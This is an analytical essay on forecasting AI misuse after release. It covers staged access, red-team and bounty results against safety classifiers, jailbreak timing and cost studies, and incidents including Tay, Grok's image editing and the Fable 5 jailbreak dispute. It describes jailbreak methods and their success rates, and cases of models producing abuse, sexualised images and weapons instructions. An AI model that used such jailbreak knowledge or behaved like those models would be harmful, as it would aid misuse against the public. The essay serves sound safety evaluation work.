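A trusted stage can't show how common misuse will be among the public, because that depends on how much of the later traffic comes from fraudsters. It also reveals little about how persistent misusers are. When OpenAI closed a DALL·E 2 account in April 2022, the user couldn't open another, because OpenAI controlled who got in. After the broad release that September, a banned user could have signed up again with a new email address, unless OpenAI recognised them. The same ban might therefore end one person's misuse in a trusted stage but only interrupt it after broad release, so a developer that assumed bans would work as well later would be too optimistic.

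Resale of access should be rare when a developer admits only a few organisations. The resellers described earlier depend on opening accounts in bulk, which is hard when somebody checks each applicant. Sharing still happens, as with the contractor's employee who apparently helped the Discord group, but we can't tell from that case what a market with thousands of accounts would look like.

A trusted stage could include misuse that the developer can't trace. If a vetted company builds a product on an AI model, its customers' requests may all arrive through the company's account. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that companies attach a code to each request so it can tell their end users apart. Without the codes, a vetted company with a million customers could look like a single trusted user, and a small amount of fraud might be very hard to spot.

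### Would a lottery help?

A developer could try to make its early users more like the public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral third party choose who gets early access, to uncover a wider range of uses. It adds that auditors would then worry less about losing access if they published unflattering results. This selection process would probably help reveal bias and unexpected uses. But the third party would presumably still turn away anyone who looked like a criminal, so the early stage couldn't show what share of the public is hostile.

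A lottery that admitted applicants at random, without vetting them, would remove that problem, but it would have to be large. Suppose, as before, that 1 person in 10,000 is hostile. A group of 3,000 winners would have a 74% chance of including no hostile users. A group of 30,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but one is far too few to estimate a rate. To estimate the hostile share to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, the developer would need around 100 hostile users and therefore about a million winners. It would also have to recognise every hostile user. If it caught only half, its estimate would be half the true figure.

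In July 2022, OpenAI invited a million people from the DALL·E 2 waiting list, a stage of about that size. OpenAI didn't say whether it invited them in random order, but they were presumably much more like the general public than the first few hundred users were. If OpenAI had published their misuse rate, it would probably have been the best forecast of misuse in September.

Even a random draw would represent only the people who applied. Enthusiasts apply early, while many fraudsters probably wait until a product is widely available and others have shown how to profit from it, which would make the estimate of misuse too low. The estimate could also be too high, because a reseller could enter the lottery under thousands of false names.

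Scarce access might also lead some winners to follow the rules for fear of losing their place, and others to sell theirs. 100 hostile users scattered among a million winners would have fewer people to swap jailbreaks with than 10,000 hostile users of an open service, so measuring misuse among winners would underestimate how much it spreads by copying.

The most serious objection is that a lottery deliberately gives access to hostile people. For an image generator, a good estimate may justify a few forbidden pictures. For Mythos Preview, on the same assumption, a lottery with a million winners would have given about 100 hostile people a powerful hacking tool before defenders had finished using it. If the developer switched off the dangerous abilities during the lottery, the people who wanted them would have little reason to enter, and the developer would again be measuring the wrong group.

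### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI's main argument for releasing models in steps is that nobody can foresee all the problems. In its post on GPT-3, OpenAI says it wants to "learn as much as we can about safety and policy issues at small scale" before launching anything larger. Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research, made the same argument about DALL·E 2, telling Vox that "it's valuable to get in contact with reality". Solaiman and colleagues add that staging gives researchers time to reduce risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

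The GPT-3 results support Brundage. OpenAI had studied influence operations for years and had worked with outside experts, yet it didn't expect medical spam to be so prominent. More research before release might have corrected this, but OpenAI learned it quite easily from spammers' use of the model. OpenAI could also block them and change its rules, because the model ran on its own computers. It couldn't have done that with GPT-2, since people who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

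Vox replied that developers already knew about many of the problems, so learning more was arguably not a strong enough reason for even a limited launch of DALL·E 2. This objection applies better to bias, the article's main subject, than to misuse, because the misuse of GPT-3 had surprised OpenAI. Brundage also acknowledged in the article that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because rivals were catching up. A company competing with rivals may widen access before it has learned what it could from the last stage, and the complaints about Astra show that paying customers can also push it to do so.

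For misuse, the argument's main weakness is that developers have to do most of their learning about hostile users in the later steps, when strangers get access. DALL·E 2 expanded gradually from hundreds of users to thousands and then a million, which gave OpenAI several chances to compare misuse rates before it opened the service to everyone. OpenAI's plan for Astra, to go from vetted organisations to all paying customers within days, would leave almost no time for such comparisons.

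Gradual deployment also works best when misuse is common, fairly mild and easy to see, like medical spam. A developer can let some of it happen, count it and respond. The developer can't learn the rate of catastrophic attacks this way, because that would take several attacks and even one would be too many.

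## Can hired attackers stand in for the public before release?

A trusted stage contains few hostile users, so developers often pay people to play that role before a release. OpenAI used several kinds of attacker on GPT-5.6, a family of models it launched in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-team organisations had access from 3 June, about five weeks before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, attacked the safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI also ran software that searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip.

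### What each kind of attacker measures

Private red teams mainly find flaws for the developer to fix, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything its testers found. The testers had worked on its earlier launches, so they already knew its rules and how its safeguards worked. OpenAI also showed them things the public never sees, such as the classifiers' verdicts in real time. They should therefore find a jailbreak faster than a stranger working alone, though thousands of strangers searching at once might still find one sooner.

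Software can try far more prompts than people can. With all safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's software let the model complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. That figure fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but a different jailbreak might still work.

Bug bounties and public contests bring in hundreds of people of mixed ability. Contests are good for comparing models because everyone attacks them under the same rules. AISI ran one with the security company Gray Swan, and AISI researcher Davies (2025) used the results in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, to check whether more capable models resist attack better. They did, but only slightly. A model's score on a difficult science test explained about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies thinks developers' deliberate investment in safeguards matters much more.

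The success rate in a contest is a poor forecast of the public's success rate. The 464 people in the 2026 contest described earlier succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, but the organisers chose the tasks, and every participant was there to attack, whereas most members of the public never attempt an attack.

### Anthropic's two trials

Anthropic has tried both an invited group and an open one. In 2024 it tested a prototype of its "constitutional classifiers", which screen the requests a model receives and the answers it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied to a bounty programme and that Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. Anthropic's post of the same title (2025) describes a public demonstration in February 2025, which anyone could attack for a week. In both trials,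 the classifiers protected a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 over two months | 3,700 over a week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8 on chemical weapons |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus a borderline case |

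In the bounty, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across several reports. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a fault in the installation, which let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the safeguards.

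In the public demonstration, the safeguards held for five days, but four people got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported no successes in perhaps 2,600 hours of attacks.

Luck could be part of the reason the public demonstration produced a universal jailbreak and the trial with invited experts did not. The demonstration accounted for slightly under half of the two trials' combined hours, so if the two systems had been equally hard to break, the only universal jailbreak would have turned up there almost half the time. Luck is a worse explanation for the four people who got through every question, because under the same assumption all four would have been in the demonstration only about 4% of the time.

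The systems probably weren't equally hard to break, though. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product but must also have stopped many attacks. Anthropic had since built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration probably used that version or a similar one, since both focused on chemical weapons, but Anthropic doesn't say so outright.

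Participants also got better feedback in the demonstration than in the bounty. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and they could keep trying. In the bounty, most people could resubmit only once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated people who kept setting them off.

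A developer would have to give hired attackers and the public the same safeguards, questions and feedback to find out what the public adds. Even then, a public demonstration attracts people willing to tell the developer what they found. Someone who wanted a jailbreak for a crime would have good reason to stay away or to keep quiet about a success.

The pay may also have limited how strong the attacks were. The bounty cost Anthropic about $20 per hour of attack. Participants earned the reward for a question once they had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger incentives might have produced better attacks.

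*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, whose red teamers included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research non-profit FAR.AI. The paper reports that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, and that the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The low refusal rate is a clear improvement on the prototype, but the lack of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement. If such a jailbreak still took 3,700 hours to find on average, as in the demonstration, the search formula from earlier gives a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

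### How long government testers need

AISI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by timing its own team. Davies reports that the team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later, around 40 times as long. But the team spent the 10 minutes reusing an attack that was already public, while the seven hours presumably includes the time taken to find one.

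The time needed to jailbreak a single model can also vary widely with the type of request. For one model that Davies describes, AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put most of their effort into preventing a narrow set of dangers, so a long jailbreak time for biological weapons is almost no evidence that a fraudster would find the model hard to misuse. Jailbreak times for different companies' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

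AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried by the time of the talk in December 2025, and it has jailbroken others since. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable.

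On GPT-5.6, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and it could see the classifiers' decisions as they happened. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably have needed longer, but nobody has published how much longer. If it took ten times as long, "within hours" would become days or weeks, and a criminal group could easily spend that much time.

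OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. When testers succeed every time, their success no longer helps anyone choose between models or decide on a release date. The time they needed in each round would be more useful. If it had risen from two hours in the first round to 200 in the last, the fixes would have made jailbreaks harder to find. The system card doesn't give these times.

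Davies himself calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". His team keeps developing better attacks, so a model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less time now, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

### What a jailbreak costs

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking AI models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined 67 known jailbreaking techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers tested the attacks on four leading models in the week of 13 July 2026, in five areas, including biological weapons and hacking.

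Each attack was first tested on eight harmful requests per area. If it worked on at least half, it was tested on 24 more, and if it passed again, it was tested on a full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
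|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also says the $58 attack on Grok worked in every area. That seems to be a mistake, because the full report counts a jailbreak if it works in any one area, and none of the expert's 500 attacks was universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.5.

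Expertise made a big difference on the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The dollar figures are based on random search, so a skilled attacker could probably spend less. But they also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which most people don't. FAR.AI therefore treats the prices mainly as a way to compare models. Its automatic graders also missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgement, so the true counts may be higher.

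When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a 0.3% success rate would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful.

Whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends as much on the testers as on the model. AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before launch, while FAR.AI found none a few days after launch. All of FAR.AI's attacks on GPT-5.5 also failed, although AISI had broken that model. OpenAI's late fixes may explain part of the difference for GPT-5.6, but AISI also had more inside information and could adapt its attacks.

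### Forecasting failures that testers never see

A test in which every attack fails is still informative, because some attacks come closer to working than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in a release much larger than the test.

The method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. A query that the model nearly always refuses might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A forecast then takes four steps:

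1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 test queries that all seek the same harmful information.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities, convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line that relates the scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.
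4. Extend the line to see how dangerous the worst query in a much larger number would be.

If one query in n has at least a probability Q(n) of producing a harmful answer, the straight line means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). Then −log Q(n) has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and should shrink by another quarter, to 2.25, for 10,000 queries. That gives the worst query in 10,000 a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 would have a chance of about 2%. Statistical theory gives some support for the line, since the highest values in large samples often follow one of a few standard patterns, but Jones and colleagues rely mostly on how well it fits their data.

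The same line can forecast the chance that the model gives at least one harmful answer when users send n queries once each. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total is about 63%, even though no single query is much use to an attacker.

For the main misuse tests, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 of them to forecast how likely the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful response. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the rest must have been far off. But the probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average error was under two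 percentage points. Underestimates are worse for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

Those tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings. A smaller test asked each query at least 100 times and checked the answers for a key piece of information. Its forecasts used 100–1,000 test queries to predict the results of 1,000–10,000 later ones, and were off by a factor of only about 1.5. In some cases, the most dangerous query in the test set had less than a 50% chance of getting that information, while the most dangerous one in the larger set had more than a 50% chance. The method predicted this 75% of the time.

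The forecasts can change a lot with the choice of test queries, since they use only the top ten. They also assume that test queries and later ones come from the same source. That was true in these experiments, because the same AI model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when the source changes, and that real attackers may adapt.

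Suppose, in the example above, that 1 public query in 1,000 comes from someone with a jailbreak that works 30% of the time. About ten of 10,000 public queries would then come from such people, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In the forecast, even the most dangerous query had only a 0.6% chance of working. That figure was calculated correctly, but from test queries that included none written by someone with that jailbreak.

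A developer could use its red team's queries for the test instead. It would then learn what might happen if the red team sent 100 times as many queries of the same kind. This is useful, but the public would send different queries.

OpenAI has a partial solution for a model that replaces one already open to the public. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. From those labels, it predicted that about 8.6 per 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

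Because the public wrote these conversations, the forecast should include ordinary misuse at roughly its real frequency. But OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it train on their data, and a careful fraudster might well opt out. The sample also can't include people who will come only because the new model can do something the old one couldn't. A company releasing its first model has no earlier user conversations to use.

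### How many people would make the effort?

Tests with hired attackers estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes, but misuse also depends on how many people will make that effort. Suppose a public model has 10,000 hostile users. Half of them might keep trying for 10 minutes, but perhaps only 1 in 100 for seven hours. Raising the effort required from 10 minutes to seven hours would then cut the number who succeed from about 5,000 to 100. If most of the hostile users were instead patient professionals, the same increase might stop hardly anyone, but AISI's and FAR.AI's figures would be the same in both cases.

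The cost figures have the same limit. A price of $14,000 would deter almost anyone who wants to make a chatbot swear, but the novices in Clymer et al.'s safety case, who have up to $30,000, could afford it, and a state could afford it easily.

Stopping a robotaxi with a cone takes almost no effort, so the number of conings depends mainly on how many people want to do it. Companies can count conings from their first week on public roads, so they hardly need to estimate the number.

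AI developers could get some of the missing data from models they have already released. The most useful data would be on how long hostile users keep trying before they give up. Developers can see blocked requests, so if they linked accounts belonging to the same person, they could publish the number of attempts and hours behind each banned account. They would have to estimate separately how many people succeeded without setting off a filter.

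They would also need to estimate how long a typical attacker would take from how long a professional takes. If AISI breaks a model in five hours with inside information, a fraudster might need 50 or 500, or might never manage it. Having hired testers and the public attack the same safeguards, with the same feedback, would help to answer this, at least for harmless test questions.

Copying could make all of these estimates too low. If one of the 100 persistent users posts a jailbreak, the other 9,900 no longer need seven hours to find one. A developer would need to know what share of a jailbreak's users found it themselves, and how many others used it before the fix. It would also need to know how many people switch to an easier model after a refusal. With Grok at $58 and Claude at over $14,000, many would probably switch.

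## How quickly do exploits surface after broad release?

Someone usually claims to have jailbroken a major new AI model within a day of its release, though the claim may be false or trivial. A fraudster who quietly uses the same model may go unnoticed for months. How quickly exploits seem to surface therefore depends on whether one counts public claims or discovered misuse.

### Four times that are easy to confuse

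The *time to the first claimed jailbreak* ends when someone publicly claims to have bypassed a model's safeguards, whether or not the claim is true. The *time to the first confirmed serious jailbreak* ends when someone other than the finder confirms that a jailbreak unlocks something dangerous. The *time to the first real harm* ends when misuse of the model hurts someone, with or without a jailbreak. All three start at release, whereas the detection lag starts at the first misuse.

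Suppose a model opens to the public on 1 March and a hobbyist posts a claimed jailbreak that evening. On 5 March a fraudster starts using the model, without a jailbreak, and his first victim loses money on 20 March. An independent laboratory confirms a jailbreak for weapons instructions on 10 April, and the developer notices the fraudster on 1 July. The first claim comes less than a day after release, the first harm after 19 days and the first confirmed serious jailbreak after 40 days. The detection lag, counted from the fraudster's first use, is 118 days.

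When someone slashes a robotaxi's tyres, the attack, the harm and its discovery usually happen within minutes of each other, but with AI models there can be long gaps between them.

The table gives the times for several cases. A blank cell means that the time is unknown or doesn't apply.

| Case | Opened | First claimed jailbreak | First confirmed serious jailbreak | First real harm | Detection lag |
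|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot | 23 March 2016 | Under a day | | Under a day | Under a day |
| Anthropic's public classifier demonstration | February 2025 | | Sixth or seventh day | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Under a day | | | |
| Grok's image editing on X | Late December 2025 | None needed | | Within days | |
| Claude Fable 5, first release | 9 June 2026 | Under a day | | | |
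| Claude Fable 5, second release | 1 July 2026 | About two days | | | |
| AkiraBot spam, using an OpenAI model | | | | | About four months |
| Hacking of Vietnamese organisations, using Claude | | | | | Up to nine months |

Only one case has a date for a confirmed serious jailbreak, and it comes from Anthropic's demonstration rather than ordinary use. Claimed jailbreaks are easy to date because the people who make the claims want attention. Confirming one requires the method and the expertise to judge what it unlocked, but both finders and developers have good reasons to keep a dangerous method private.

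### GPT-5, Tay and Grok

OpenAI released GPT-5 after about 5,000 hours of red teaming, and at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. These groups probably did far less searching than OpenAI's testers. One used a technique similar to one Microsoft had described in 2024.

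The three groups were security companies, which gain from the publicity. Two reported getting instructions for a simple petrol bomb, which are easy to find elsewhere, and OpenAI's testers may have concentrated on more serious dangers. The third, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without safety instructions from the business using it, and 57.1% with basic instructions. The claims are good evidence that GPT-5's safeguards had gaps but poor evidence that the 5,000 hours of testing achieved little.

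Microsoft had a similar experience long before ChatGPT, when it put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got Tay to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, in *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness the company had overlooked, although it had tested Tay with varied groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people used in China. That was far more exposure than any trusted stage provides, but the users and setting were different, and Microsoft learned little from it about what Twitter's users would do.

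Users needed no jailbreak to abuse Grok around January 2026. In late December, xAI gave X users an easy way to have Grok edit pictures other people had posted. Within days, many were asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total may include pictures of invented people, so it isn't a count of victims.

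Most of these users were probably not attackers in the ordinary sense, and a red team looking for clever ways past Grok's safeguards could have missed the problem. Much of the abuse was visible to anyone on X, so detection wasn't what delayed xAI's response. The company limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced tighter restrictions on editing pictures of real people about five days later.

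### Fable 5's first four days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version, with safeguards, of Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability that Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

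The bug bounty programme 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on release day, and 11 worked, according to *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). 0DIN had counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's safeguards had probably improved a lot. But Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks 0DIN tried or what the 11 unlocked, which could range from rude jokes to attack code. 0DIN also has a testing product to sell. If the 11 did work, anyone who already knew them could have used them that day without searching for new ones.

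A hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions soon after release, and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Its review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. The review is some evidence against Pliny's claim, but it could find only what Anthropic's systems and staff recognise as dangerous.

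Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing people familiar with Amazon, reports that the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, by the same account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, also stressing that other companies' models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, which makes the warning sound less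 accidental.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, less than four days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, and American rules can treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it, so it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

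### Was the jailbreak serious?

The government was concerned that the jailbreak gave the public some of Mythos' hacking ability. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said this on X the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks considered a bypass serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they weren't as capable as Mythos.

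A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. But administration officials told Axios that they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

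Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had sent her Amazon's paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She thinks Fable 5 did ordinary defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't block such work without making the model worse at fixing software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her.

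However, known and planted flaws are a weak test of what else the technique might unlock. A beginner and a grandmaster can both spot checkmate in one move, so such an easy puzzle doesn't show who is the better player. A stronger test would use flaws that only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability, but it describes no such test in its post. It does report that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

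Other outsiders had less information. Techzine judges the jailbreak minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admits that it knows few of the specifics. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) took the opposite view in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. His two-sentence post gives no evidence about what they obtained.

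The evidence favours Anthropic's view that the output in Amazon's report was not dangerous. It is less clear on whether Anthropic should have paused the model while it checked. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

The government may have had other reasons to act. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 launched. The speed of the shutdown is therefore a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

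### The return

Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence for about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

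The suspension lasted 19 days, while the hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and his co-authors retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. The two aren't directly comparable, because negotiations in Washington may have taken longer than the engineering. But the episode suggests that how quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak may matter less once a government doubts the fix.

Within about two days of Fable 5's return, a researcher claimed on X to have jailbroken it again, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026), which treats the story as rumour. Anthropic had said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public had had access for less than four of the 21 days since launch. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in mid-July, which is better evidence, though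 its attacks couldn't adapt to the model's replies.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

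The scale runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get its level.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
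| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops and rates it CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors might raise if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine it with other jailbreaks.

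Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious if no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces the same output today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the output gives an attacker nothing new.

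The dispute over Fable 5 is mostly about capability gain. Amazon's technique would be CJS-0, however easy it was to copy, if weaker models could produce everything it unlocked. If it gave the public Mythos' special abilities, its ease of use would make it very serious. Both sides would have known what to test if they had used a severity score, though the score wouldn't have settled which case was true.

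The scale also shows how little a developer can learn from counting claimed jailbreaks. Hall's 11 jailbreaks might all be CJS-0, or one might be critical. A developer that relied on the count could worry more about a model with 11 trivial jailbreaks than about a model with a single critical one.

A weakness of the scale is that a jailbreak's level falls as other models improve. Danny Jenkins, who heads the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. If most public models could do that, a jailbreak that let Fable 5 do it too would score low because it added little, but the attack would harm victims just as much. Anthropic's approach makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since criminals could use another, but it is a poor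 guide to how dangerous public AI models are overall. The scale also covers only hacking, so it can't rate a jailbreak for biological weapons or ordinary fraud.

Developers also have an incentive to call jailbreaks minor. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the new scale but objects that developers still grade reports about their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the system well and might also gain work from such a change. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released a first version of a severity framework by November 2026. A shared scale should make the members' ratings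 easier to compare, but the members are still the companies whose models are being rated.

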